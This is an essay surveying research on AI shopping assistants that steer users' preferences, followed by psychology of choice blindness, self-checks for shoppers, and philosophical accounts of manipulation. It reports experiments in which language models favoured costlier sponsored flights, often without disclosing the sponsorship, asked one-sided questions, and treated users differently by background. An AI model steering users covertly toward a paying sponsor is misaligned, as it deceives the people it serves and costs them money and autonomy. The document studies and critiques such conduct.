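Allouah and colleagues used their scores to calculate the price increase that would offset an "Overall Pick" label. For Claude Sonnet 4, the label raises a product's score by 1.060, and multiplying the price by *r* lowers it by 1.623 × ln *r*. These effects cancel when ln *r* is 0.653, so *r* is about 1.92. A seller with the label could therefore charge about 92% more without this agent buying the product less often.

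### Comparing recommendations with quality

An assistant that recommends one brand far more often than others may be right about the brand. The cleanest way to check is to give it a choice that has a correct answer. Allouah and colleagues showed agents products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. No products were sponsored in these tests, so an auditor who finds that an assistant overlooks the better product in 15% of cases can't assume that money is the reason.

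The size of the quality gap between products also matters, because a shopper loses little when a biasing phrase tips a choice between two nearly equal products but a lot when it steers her away from a much better one. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) describes a test that controls how much better the best option is and then adds biasing phrases to a worse one. Even capable models sometimes passed over the best option.

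For real products, an auditor can use laboratory measurements of qualities such as noise reduction and battery life, and check whether the same product costs less elsewhere. Published reviews are less useful as an independent standard because the assistant may have used them, in which case agreement shows only that it repeated them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't measure quality, so their audit shows that the advice is inconsistent, but not that it is bad.

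### Whose side the assistant is on

Payment can influence an assistant through its instructions, which the shopper doesn't see. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 23 models acting as booking assistants. A user asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheaper one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The instructions encouraged the model to favour the sponsoring airlines but left the decision to it. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline couldn't be mistaken for an effect of sponsorship.

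Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the instructions did not reliably change the results.

The description of the user affected what the models recommended. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of users with signs of a privileged background and 49% of those with signs of a disadvantaged one. Even when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time. An audit that uses a single invented customer would miss these differences between users.

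Wu and colleagues also told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many models then recommended the sponsored flight less, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more, often in over 90% of trials. An auditor who is shown a customer-first instruction therefore still has to test what the assistant does.

In another experiment, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's answers. But when models mentioned a sponsored flight, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Because sponsorship was random, an even-handed assistant should describe the sponsored flight more favourably no more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so about 95% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did.

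The researchers used GPT-4o to judge which flight an answer favoured. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which repeated the tests on twelve models, found that some of the original results depend on which model does the judging. Auditors who use an AI judge should have people grade a sample of the same answers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did for most of their classifications.

Sponsorship helped a product in these experiments, whereas a "Sponsored" label hurt it slightly in the mock shop. The likely reason is that the agent in the mock shop was working for a shopper and saw the label on somebody else's page, while the agent in the flight tests was working for a company that earned a commission. Wadi and Ma tested the effect of role directly in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which Li cites, by varying whom the agent acted for. According to their subtitle, role assignment "induces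 sponsorship bias". So a test that addresses a model as the shopper's own helper may be a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside a retailer's website.

### Telling payment, page content and training apart

A skewed recommendation can come from payment, from what sellers write on their pages, or from leanings the model acquired in training. The source matters because it affects who is responsible. If the assistant's owner takes money to favour a product, the owner is responsible. If a seller has written its page to appeal to AI models, the owner may not know about it.

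The content of a product page can have a large effect on what an AI agent buys. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. This made no reliable difference in three-quarters of the tests, but in the rest it raised the product's share of sales considerably. One mousepad's share rose by 22 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer.

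A model's leanings from training are easiest to see when nothing else distinguishes the products. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that well-known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical. Their dominance disappeared once quality differed at all, and product features then explained 82% of the variation in recommendations. This suggests that a famous name works mostly as a tiebreaker. But such tests give the model a list of products. When a shopper asks an open question, the model may have to generate the list itself, and it might never include a brand it has little information about.

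*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* proposes that models also favour information according to the source it is attributed to. An auditor can test this by putting different publications' names above the same review.

To separate the causes in a mock shop, an auditor changes one and holds the others fixed:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Which product is sponsored, at random, and whether the assistant works for the shop or the shopper | Brands and descriptions |
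| Page content | Swap the sales language between products, or replace it with plain facts | Brands, with no sponsor |
| Training | Swap the brand names, or use invented ones | Descriptions, with no sponsor |

Testing all the combinations is safer than running these as three separate experiments, because the effect of one cause can depend on another. Suppose a model picks a famous brand of headphones over an unknown one 95% of the time when the descriptions are identical, but 10% of the time when the unknown pair has a longer battery life. Both figures measure the same preference for the famous brand, and an auditor who ran only one version would greatly overstate or understate it.

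The consumer product allows much less control, since an outsider can't switch a sponsor on or off. She can paste the same product list into the chat with the brand names swapped, which tests for leanings from training under more realistic conditions. To test the effect of payment, she has to look for changes the company makes. OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. An auditor who had saved answers from July could use a difference-in-differences comparison, checking how answers changed in those markets against how they changed in a country where advertising stayed the same, to avoid mistaking the effect of a model update for that of payment.

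Even a well-designed mock shop shows only how a model behaves when it receives a commercial instruction. Usually, only a company's records can show whether it gives such instructions.

### Why a skewed recommendation isn't a changed preference

An audit can measure what an assistant shows people, but only experiments with people can measure how it affects them. Even if an audit proves that an assistant recommends the $160 headphones to commuters because the manufacturer pays, a shopper may ignore the advice, or buy the headphones without caring about quiet any more than she did before. An assistant may also give her a balanced shortlist after a one-sided question has already changed what she cares about, and the transcript may not reveal that change.

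The mock-shop results apply directly to purchases only when a shopping agent buys without asking the user, because the model's choice is the purchase. Even then, they contain no information about the recipient's taste.

Simulated shoppers are poor substitutes for real ones, although they are cheap and can be surveyed repeatedly. Buecheler and colleagues cite a test based on 31,865 real online shopping sessions, in which the best language model working from instructions alone predicted the shopper's next action correctly only 11.86% of the time. The models also tended to buy more than the real shoppers did. Wadi and Ma found that their agents searched more extensively than human shoppers in field data. People were less likely to inspect products lower on the page, while the agents were least likely to inspect those in the middle.

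AI models may also respond to different sales techniques than people do. The low-stock warning had almost no effect on any of the models Buecheler and colleagues tested, although research on persuasion treats scarcity as a strong influence on people. They tried only one wording and had no human comparison group, so the result only hints at a difference. Still, an auditor who used simulated shoppers to look for harmful techniques could easily dismiss one that works on people.

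Simulated shoppers with fixed preferences are useful, as in Li's experiment, because they give a test a right answer to score against. But they can't acquire an induced preference, and if a simulated shopper's preferences are allowed to change, they change by a rule that the researcher wrote.

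## Checking one's own taste as a shopper

A single shopper can't compare herself with a hold-out group, but she can change the conditions in which she chooses and see whether her choice changes too. She can learn more this way than by asking herself why she wants the headphones. Most people who used Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chatbot noticed no bias, and older experiments suggest that people are often wrong about what influenced them.

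### Why looking inward is weak evidence

In the 1970s, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded from this and similar experiments that people can't directly observe what causes their judgements. When asked for a reason, they name whatever cause seems plausible.

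In another of these experiments, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected this pair to bring Tide to mind. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, students said, for example, that Tide was the best-known detergent or that they liked the box. Both statements may have been true, but they don't explain why the word pairs made the answer more common.

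People also blame influences that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. So if the headphones shopper feels that the "Best for commuters" label swayed her, that doesn't prove it did.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also expect people to be right when an influence is noticeable and plausible. The label is both, but shoppers can much more easily overlook the order of the list or a feature that the assistant never mentioned.

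### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. In some of the 15 rounds, the researchers then handed over the chosen photograph or, in three rounds, used a card trick to hand over the rejected one, and asked for reasons for the choice. People spotted 13% of the swaps at once and no more than 26% in all, including those they mentioned afterwards. They defended the rejected face with as much confidence and detail as the chosen one, and some of their reasons fitted only the rejected face. The researchers call this choice blindness.

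Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with 180 shoppers in a Swedish supermarket. The shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, then tried their favourite of each pair again. Each jar had a compartment at both ends, so the researchers could turn it over and serve the other product instead. Shoppers detected only about a third of the swaps, even though the researchers counted remarks such as "it tasted sweeter the second time" as detections. They missed more than half of the swaps between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam. Letting people take home the product they had chosen didn't make them more likely to notice.

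A swap can also change what people choose later. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people the same pairs of faces twice. Without a swap, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap, they did so 57% of the time. When they hadn't noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so they chose the face they had first rejected more than half the time. In a second experiment, looking at the rejected face for ten seconds changed later choices less than the swap did, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the result.

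However, the change may not last. Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the faces experiment with 32 people in Singapore (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). About six minutes after choosing, participants' ratings had shifted towards the faces they believed they had chosen. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect had disappeared.

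The most serious criticism is that people notice the swaps and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer and reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, which raised the total to 92%. The ten people who had reported nothing during the task later identified almost seven of their eight swaps on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. People's pupils also widened, a sign of surprise, at swaps they didn't report. When the researchers used black-and-white faces, the total was 72%.

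Some of the later answers may have been guesses, and a shopper may react differently to a swapped jar of jam than to an apparent computer error. But the criticism is strong enough that we shouldn't treat the early detection rates as a measure of how many shoppers don't know what they want. Familiarity matters too. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites an experiment in which children caught about 85% of swaps between chocolate brands they knew. A first-time buyer of noise-cancelling headphones has no such experience.

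People have some insight into how they make choices. In the experiments reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, participants said how much weight they had given each feature of a product or other option. Their answers correlated with the weights that best explained their choices at 0.57 to 0.86, depending on the experiment, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The headphones shopper can therefore probably say how much she cares about quiet now, but she is less likely to know whether the assistant's question made her care.

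Better questions can help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013), people detected 80% of the swaps when an expert guided them through describing how they had made a choice. A shopper has no such expert, but she can ask herself some structured questions. Most of the evidence for the following checks comes from research done for other purposes, so it supports them only indirectly.

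### Checks before and during the conversation

A shopper can **write down her needs and budget before asking** the assistant, then compare any new wish with what she wanted before. She needs a written note because people's memories of their earlier opinions shift to match their new ones. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own views and changed their minds as a result. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, the students reported their new opinion.

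The note should include broader aims, such as arriving at work rested or spending less on gadgets, because a list of features contains only those she already knows about. A novice hiker who has never heard of boot widths can't write them down, so wanting something that isn't in the note doesn't prove that the assistant steered her. She may also want to keep some of the note from the assistant. Salvi and colleagues' chatbots seemed to sell more sponsored books when they linked the books to the reader's tastes, and a full list of her aims would give an assistant more aims to link products to.

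**Asking which important feature hasn't come up** tests whether she would still want the product if she knew the other relevant facts. In Li's experiment with simulated shoppers, a neutral second question removed nearly all of the harm done by a slanted first one. But the assistant chooses the answer, so it could name another feature on which the $160 pair does well, and she might start caring about that feature just because it came up. It is safer to ask what people who returned the $160 pair complained about, and to check the answer against customer reviews.

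A shopper can **ask for the best case for the option she rejected** to test whether she still endorses her preference after considering the alternative. In a 1984 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence. People tend to find fault with studies that contradict their views. Telling participants to be fair didn't help, but they were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

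This check also counters a sales method the persuasive chatbots often used, which was to describe the rival books flatly or attach warnings to them. But an argument for the $90 pair is also persuasion. In Taya and colleagues' experiment, giving reasons for liking a face seemed to raise people's opinion of it, whether or not they had chosen it. The shopper should therefore ask for equally long arguments for both pairs, and give more weight to reasons that match her note than to those that only sound good.

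### A second opinion and a blind comparison

A shopper can repeat her request without the stored profile, or with another assistant. This is the closest she can get to finding out what she would want without the first assistant's influence. She should paste in her original request, because if she asks for something the first assistant suggested, such as "noise-cancelling headphones", she carries its influence into the second conversation.

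The evidence for this check comes from audits of assistants, not studies of shoppers. It shows that an assistant's list of products often changes when someone repeats the question, so one repeat isn't enough. Suppose the $160 pair comes first in four out of five answers with her profile and in one out of five without it. If we randomly divided those ten answers into two groups of five, we would get a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so the difference could be due to chance. She would do better to look at what the answers have in common, such as whether they all treat noise cancellation as essential for commuters.

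Agreement between two assistants is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may have been trained on the same reviews or receive product information from the same retailers. The shopper also reads the second answer with the first in mind.

**Comparing the options with the brand and recommendation hidden** tests what the shopper would want if she had the same facts without the assistant's presentation. A friend can copy each product's price, weight, battery life and measured noise reduction into a table, label the products A, B and C, and shuffle the order. Shuffling matters because an option's position can affect which one people choose, as it did in the stockings study.

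People's general impression of something can affect how they judge its details, even when those details haven't changed. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. Most of those who saw the friendly interview found his accent attractive, while most of the others found it irritating. Students who disliked him said his accent was one of the reasons. Similarly, a shopper may believe she admires an audio brand for its sound, when she likes the sound because she admires the brand.

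If the shopper can try the headphones with the logos covered, she should do so several times. Someone who can't tell two pairs apart has a 50% chance of choosing the more expensive pair in a single trial, but only a 1 in 32 chance of choosing it five times in a row. Hiding the brand can also hide useful information, such as how well the company handles repairs. And if the conversation has made her care more about quiet, she will still care more about it during the blind comparison, so this test can detect the effect of a label but not a change of taste.

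### Waiting, and asking where the wish came from

**Waiting and then choosing again** tests whether she still endorses the preference when the conversation is no longer fresh. The delay gives any temporary influence time to wear off. Two weeks would be reasonable for headphones, since the effect that Taya and colleagues found had disappeared by then. The delay may not improve her thinking, though. Studies of whether people choose better after taking their minds off a decision have had mixed results, according to Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*.

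But a delay can also make the new wish more permanent. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people "chose" between two holiday destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too quickly to see. The screen had shown only meaningless symbols, but people still came to prefer the destination they believed they had chosen, and some of these changes were present up to three years later. The shopper should therefore stay undecided between the two pairs during the two weeks, and not tell herself that she has picked the $160 pair and is just waiting to pay. Buying it first would weaken the check further, because people tend to value things more once they own them.

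Waiting can mislead her in the other direction if she forgets true information along with the sales talk. Before choosing again, she should reread the plain facts about both pairs, but not the conversation.

**A shopper can ask whether she would mind learning how her preference arose.** This is Christman's standard. She can't find the cause by searching her memory, so she can instead imagine two explanations: that the assistant asked about noise cancellation to help commuters, or that it asked to increase the shop's profit. If she would be content with her preference either way, she doesn't need to find out which is true. If the second would bother her, she does need to know, and the company probably hasn't disclosed it.

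The best evidence on this check comes from Salvi and colleagues' study, in which most people who had kept their book still wanted it after the debriefing. Imagining an explanation is a weaker test than receiving one, because people may not predict their own reactions well. The assistant may also have shaped the values the shopper uses in this check.

Brown argues that we can learn about ourselves from friends and relatives who know us well, as well as through introspection. A friend may remember the shopper complaining about noisy trains long before she opened the chat.

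### The headphones shopper's results

Suppose she runs all seven checks before paying. The table gives one possible result for each.

| Result | What it would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Her note doesn't mention noise | The wish is new, or she hadn't put it into words before | That the assistant steered her |
| She learns that the $160 pair is heavier, and still prefers it | Her preference survives one fact that had been missing | That nothing else is missing |
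| She switches after reading the best case for the $90 pair | Her ranking wasn't firm | That the $90 pair suits her true taste |
| Another assistant also recommends noise cancellation | The advice isn't peculiar to one company or profile | That the two assistants reached it independently |
| She picks the $90 pair when she can't see brands or labels | The presentation probably tipped her choice | That she doesn't care about quiet |
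| After two weeks, she still wants the $160 pair | The wish outlasted the conversation | That she would have had it without the assistant |
| She would mind if profit had prompted the question | Whether she accepts the wish depends on the company's motive | That profit was the motive |

Some combinations of results are stronger evidence than any single result. If she chooses the $160 pair blind, still wants it two weeks later, and her friend remembers the complaints about trains, she has good reason to treat the preference as her own, even if she would never have thought of noise cancellation herself. If she wants the pair only when she can see the label, and her best reason for buying it is that it's "best for commuters", she probably shouldn't spend the extra $70.

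Seven checks are a lot of work for one pair of headphones. The note is worth making every time because it takes a minute and can't be written later, but the two-week wait makes more sense for a sofa or a car. If she can borrow a noise-cancelling pair for one journey, she will also find out whether she enjoys the quiet, which she can't learn from any of the checks.

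## Judging when shaping a preference is wrong

Suppose an experiment, an audit and the shopper's own checks all suggest that the assistant made her want noise cancellation. That doesn't settle whether anybody wronged her. Philosophers usually ask whether such influence was manipulation, but they disagree about what manipulation is. Four cases bring out the differences:

- An assistant truthfully explains how noise cancellation works, and the shopper starts to want it.
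- An assistant asks only about the feature on which a sponsored product does best, as in Li's experiment.
- A chatbot labels the products it is promoting and then argues for them as hard as it can, as in one of Salvi and colleagues' groups.
- A recommender system trained on clicks fills her page with quiet products until she cares about little else, although nobody at the shop planned this.

### Hidden influence

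*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. Persuasion offers her reasons to weigh, and coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, but neither is hidden. A manipulator interferes with her decision without her noticing, usually by exploiting a weakness such as a worry or a mental shortcut. AI researchers still use this definition. For example, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

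It is hard to prove that manipulation worked on a particular person, so Susser and colleagues recommend judging the practice instead. They ask whether the influence is hidden, whether it exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and whether it targets individuals. Only the first is essential to manipulation, but targeting makes the practice more worrying.

The main example is someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of him are tempting him, but he can see what they are doing, so they aren't manipulating him. Other friends post articles about alcohol and weight gain where they know he will see them, and he stays sober without suspecting a plan. These friends are manipulating him, even though he agrees that he shouldn't drink.

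The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that it's unclear what people have to know about an influence for it not to count as hidden. For example, smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet don't know exactly how it affects them. Susser and colleagues answered that an influence is hidden if it violates assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers assume the warning is there because health officials want them to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had paid officials to print it, hoping that smokers would drink instead, the same warning would be manipulative.

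By this test, the true explanation is acceptable if the assistant gives it to help the shopper choose, but manipulative if the shop added it to sell the pair with the highest margin, because she takes it for advice. The one-sided question fails for the same reason, since shoppers assume it is meant to find out what suits them. The labelled recommendation is more like parading the martinis, but the label shows only which product the chatbot is promoting. If the chatbot also attaches warnings only to the rival products, part of its influence remains hidden. The recommender that narrows her taste doesn't manipulate her, because on this account manipulation requires somebody to intend the influence to be hidden.

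A person can also be manipulated without choosing differently. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. Susser and colleagues care about who makes the decision, not only how it turns out. So the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' experiment may also have manipulated people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway.

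The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the objection that nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative even though they are obvious. Susser and colleagues reply that this is coercion if the target can't resist, and that a target who can resist has merely acted on bad reasons. They apply this reasoning to Uber, which told drivers who were logging off how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. They consider this pressure rather than manipulation, but the messages could become manipulation if Uber secretly timed them to drivers' bills. By their test, a shopping assistant that openly nags a hesitant customer isn't manipulating him either, which suggests that the test misses some objectionable behavior.

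### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that someone acts manipulatively by trying to make another person fall short of certain ideals for belief, desire and emotion. The ideals are that a person's beliefs are true and she attends to those relevant to her decision, that her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and that her emotions fit the situation.

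The ideals are those the influencer believes in. Noggle compares this with lying, since a person who sincerely says something false is mistaken but not a liar. Similarly, an advertiser who truly believes his car will make buyers happier doesn't manipulate them, even if the advert is wrong in other ways. No technique is manipulative in itself. Describing starving children vividly can be a fair way to make somebody give their suffering its proper weight, while stirring up a partner's worries about her job to win an argument about holidays is manipulation.

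The true explanation is therefore acceptable if the company believes that noise cancellation matters for this shopper. The one-sided question is a clear case of manipulation, because Li's targeted instruction was meant to keep the rival's strength out of the conversation. Noggle counts both leading questions and deliberate omissions as ways of leading people astray. A label doesn't excuse the persuasive chatbot, since he thinks people can manipulate by tempting someone openly. The chatbot is manipulative if it is meant to make a product seem better for her than it is. The recommender isn't meant to lead anyone astray, so Noggle's account, like Susser and colleagues', doesn't count it as manipulative.

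Noggle admits that outsiders rarely know what an influencer believed, and concludes that manipulation is a poor candidate for blame and punishment. The evidence can be better with an AI assistant, because its owner's instructions are written down and researchers can question the model separately. Greubel and colleagues did this with their financial chatbot. The instruction led people away from the fund the chatbot could identify as better, and this is clear without deciding whether the chatbot has beliefs.

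Noggle's account is harder to apply to changes of taste. If a conversation makes the shopper care more about quiet, and she thinks quiet is worth $70, her desire matches her reasons and she has made no error. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a later version of the account, which he defended in a 2025 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this version also covers pressure, such as nagging, that works by making people act against their better judgement. But it still requires a mistake, so it doesn't cover a shopper who has only come to care more about quiet.

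### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four marks of manipulation that can apply to software without assuming that it has a mind:

- There is an incentive if influencing people increases the reward the system receives in training. To find one, an analyst can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the user's state of mind.
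- There is intent if the system behaves as though it were planning how its influence will serve some objective. One possible test is to change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts to keep its influence.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues call the influence persuasion if people are aware of it and agree to it, and coercion if they are aware but don't agree.
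- There is harm if the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True explanation | The company's, if the dearer pair earns it more | Present if the explanation disappears when the profit does | Low if she knows why she is hearing it | Unlikely if the feature suits her |
| One-sided question | The company's, through the sponsor | Present, because the instruction requires it | High | Likely if the rival product suits her better |
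| Labelled recommendation | The company's, through the sponsor | Present | Partial, because the label doesn't reveal the sales methods | Small if the products are equally good |
| Narrowing recommender | The system's own, if narrower tastes bring more clicks | Depends on the training method | High | Depends on the baseline |

No single mark is enough on its own, and the marks don't add up to a score. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless if it didn't. A system can also do something harmful once while trying out actions at random, which looks more like an accident than manipulation.

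This approach is most useful for judging the recommender that is blameless under the other two accounts. A system that only predicts the next click isn't planning anything, even if the customer's taste narrows as a result. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news recommender, which accepted fewer clicks early on to gain more later, comes much closer to intent.

Carroll and colleagues stress that calling a system's behaviour intentional doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that we could also infer intent from the designers' aims or the product's purpose, or ask whether harm was foreseeable, as in negligence cases. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation itself as a kind of negligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a manipulator doesn't care whether the method of influence shows people reasons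 for what they are led to do. For the narrowing recommender, it is easier to find out whether the shop checked for effects on taste than whether its software intended them. Simulations published since 2019 have shown how such systems can narrow tastes, so a large shop can hardly call the risk unforeseeable.

### Asking people how they want to be influenced

None of these accounts fully separates a change of taste that the shopper welcomes from one she doesn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose finding out her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. Meta-preferences can also be about future tastes. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms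 but would like to enjoy them, so as not to miss out on good food.

People also care about how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes that come from learning and experience, and object when somebody else changes their preferences without permission. Ashton and Franklin therefore suggest that a recommender should predict how an item would change a user's preferences and ask whether she is comfortable with that before showing her the item. Film classifications similarly warn viewers about a film's content in advance. The recommender could also show her its guesses about her taste, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct them.

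The headphones shopper might say she wants to hear about features she doesn't know, but doesn't want the assistant to raise her budget or hide a product's weaknesses. The true explanation would respect those wishes, unlike the one-sided question. A labelled sales pitch would be acceptable if she doesn't mind a chatbot arguing for a sponsor. If she also said she likes discovering new things, the recommender would have to stop filling her page with quiet products.

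An assistant could shape these wishes as well. If it first convinces her that sensible people let experts set their budgets, she may agree to everything that follows. Ashton and Franklin concede this and say nobody yet knows how easy it would be. The best reply is that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change that wish.

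Meta-preferences can still be influenced. In a study by Summers and colleagues, seeing a targeted ad once changed how people saw themselves. But if meta-preferences usually change slowly, an independent party can record them before the shopper first uses the assistant and compare them with what she says months later. The company then can't defend its influence by citing consent that the assistant itself produced.

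### Whether satisfying a new taste makes her better off

When an assistant has changed what someone wants, there is more than one way to measure whether she gained. In the earlier arithmetic, the advantage of the $160 pair was *t* × *m* × *b* − 5, where *t* is how much she cares about quiet. Suppose she has correct beliefs about the product, with *m* at 0.9 and *b* at 1, and the conversation raises *t* from 3 to 10. Suppose also that a colleague's complaints about noisy trains would have raised it to 6 anyway. The same purchase then has three values:

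- by the preferences she had before, 3 × 0.9 − 5 = −2.3
- by those she would have had without the assistant, 6 × 0.9 − 5 = +0.4
- by those she has now, 10 × 0.9 − 5 = +4

The +4 measures how much better off she is with the more expensive pair than with the cheaper one, now that she cares so much about quiet. Even that doesn't show that the conversation benefited her. If she had never started to care, she might have been just as content with the $90 pair, and she would still have the $70. But she may now be enjoying a pleasure she would otherwise have missed. Comparing those two lives requires a measure of how well each goes that doesn't depend on either set of preferences.

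Carroll and colleagues point out familiar problems with the first two measures. Many changes are beneficial, and it is unclear what should replace the recommender. Another option is to ask for the shopper's approval both before and after the change. This relies on what she says she wants, but it leaves open how to weigh her earlier self against her later one, as does the analysis of Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Processes.

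We can therefore judge some cases by welfare alone, but not others. People who chose the worse index fund lost money, which left them worse off by any preferences they were likely to have. In cases like the headphones, the verdict depends on which preferences we use, so we have to look at how the preferences changed.

Concern for welfare still supports leaving the decision to the shopper. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation replaces the choices of people who usually know their own situation with the choices of outsiders who lack important information. This applies only partly to a novice, who knows less than the assistant about headphones but more about her journey, her finances and what she would have to give up. So there is a good case for letting the assistant supply facts, but a much weaker one for letting it decide how much those facts should matter to her.

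### In defence of influence

Nobody chooses without being influenced. Susser and colleagues themselves call the uninfluenced person a fiction and say that autonomous people only partly shape their own lives. A friend who raves about her headphones shapes a shopper's taste, and so does a shop assistant who hands the shopper a pair to try. Hayek argued that wants are no less valuable for being learned. Saracay and colleagues' results strengthen the case for shaping preferences, because a novice who gets no help forming them often ends up with the wrong product.

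Some philosophers defend influence that most people would call manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation is common in human relationships and often valuable, as in courtship. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not inherently bad and helps people get along. Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips collected evidence in 1997 that critics greatly overestimate its power.

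A related defence is that somebody has to choose the order of a list, so choosing a profitable order is no worse than choosing any other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway car in which passengers can't avoid bumping into each other. One passenger, on his way to a job interview, deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse the deliberate one. A shop must likewise put something at the top of the page, but it doesn't have to put the product with the highest margin there and call it "Best for commuters".

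Susser and colleagues add that online influence differs from ordinary social influence in scale and in its use of personal data. A single instruction to Alexa for Shopping could affect hundreds of millions of customers, far more than a pushy salesman could ever meet. An assistant can also use what a particular person has told it about her worries, instead of relying on weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, as a billboard does. Phillips's evidence also predates persuasive chatbots like those Salvi and colleagues tested.

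Scale and personal data make an assistant's influence dangerous when there is a conflict of interest, but they don't make it wrong by themselves. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, says online influence should raise a red flag when it is coupled with divergent interests. If an assistant gives millions of novice hikers honest advice about boot widths, scale makes the advice more valuable, and knowing where each of them walks makes it better.

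Susser and colleagues think this misses the deeper harm to autonomy, since friends with no selfish motive can also manipulate. But they accept that people may tolerate more interference with purchases than with votes. So for most purchases, it makes sense to be more suspicious of paid influence than of well-meant influence. Human salespeople have conflicts of interest too, and the commissioned advisers studied by Greubel and colleagues also steered investors towards the worse fund. That is a reason to watch both, and it doesn't excuse the assistant.

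### Questions that lead to a verdict

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. According to the encyclopedia, a common view is that we should presume it to be wrong, but that this presumption can fail or something more important can outweigh it. A feint in football isn't wrong at all, and tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be justified. Selling more headphones is hardly a justification of that kind. A judge can work through these questions in order:

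1. What did the assistant change, and compared with what? If the shopper would have wanted the same thing after reading the plain facts, it induced no preference. A hidden attempt to influence her can still be wrong.
2. Did it give her a false belief, or leave out something that would probably have changed her mind? If the company arranged this or could easily have discovered it, the influence was wrong, even if she likes what she bought.
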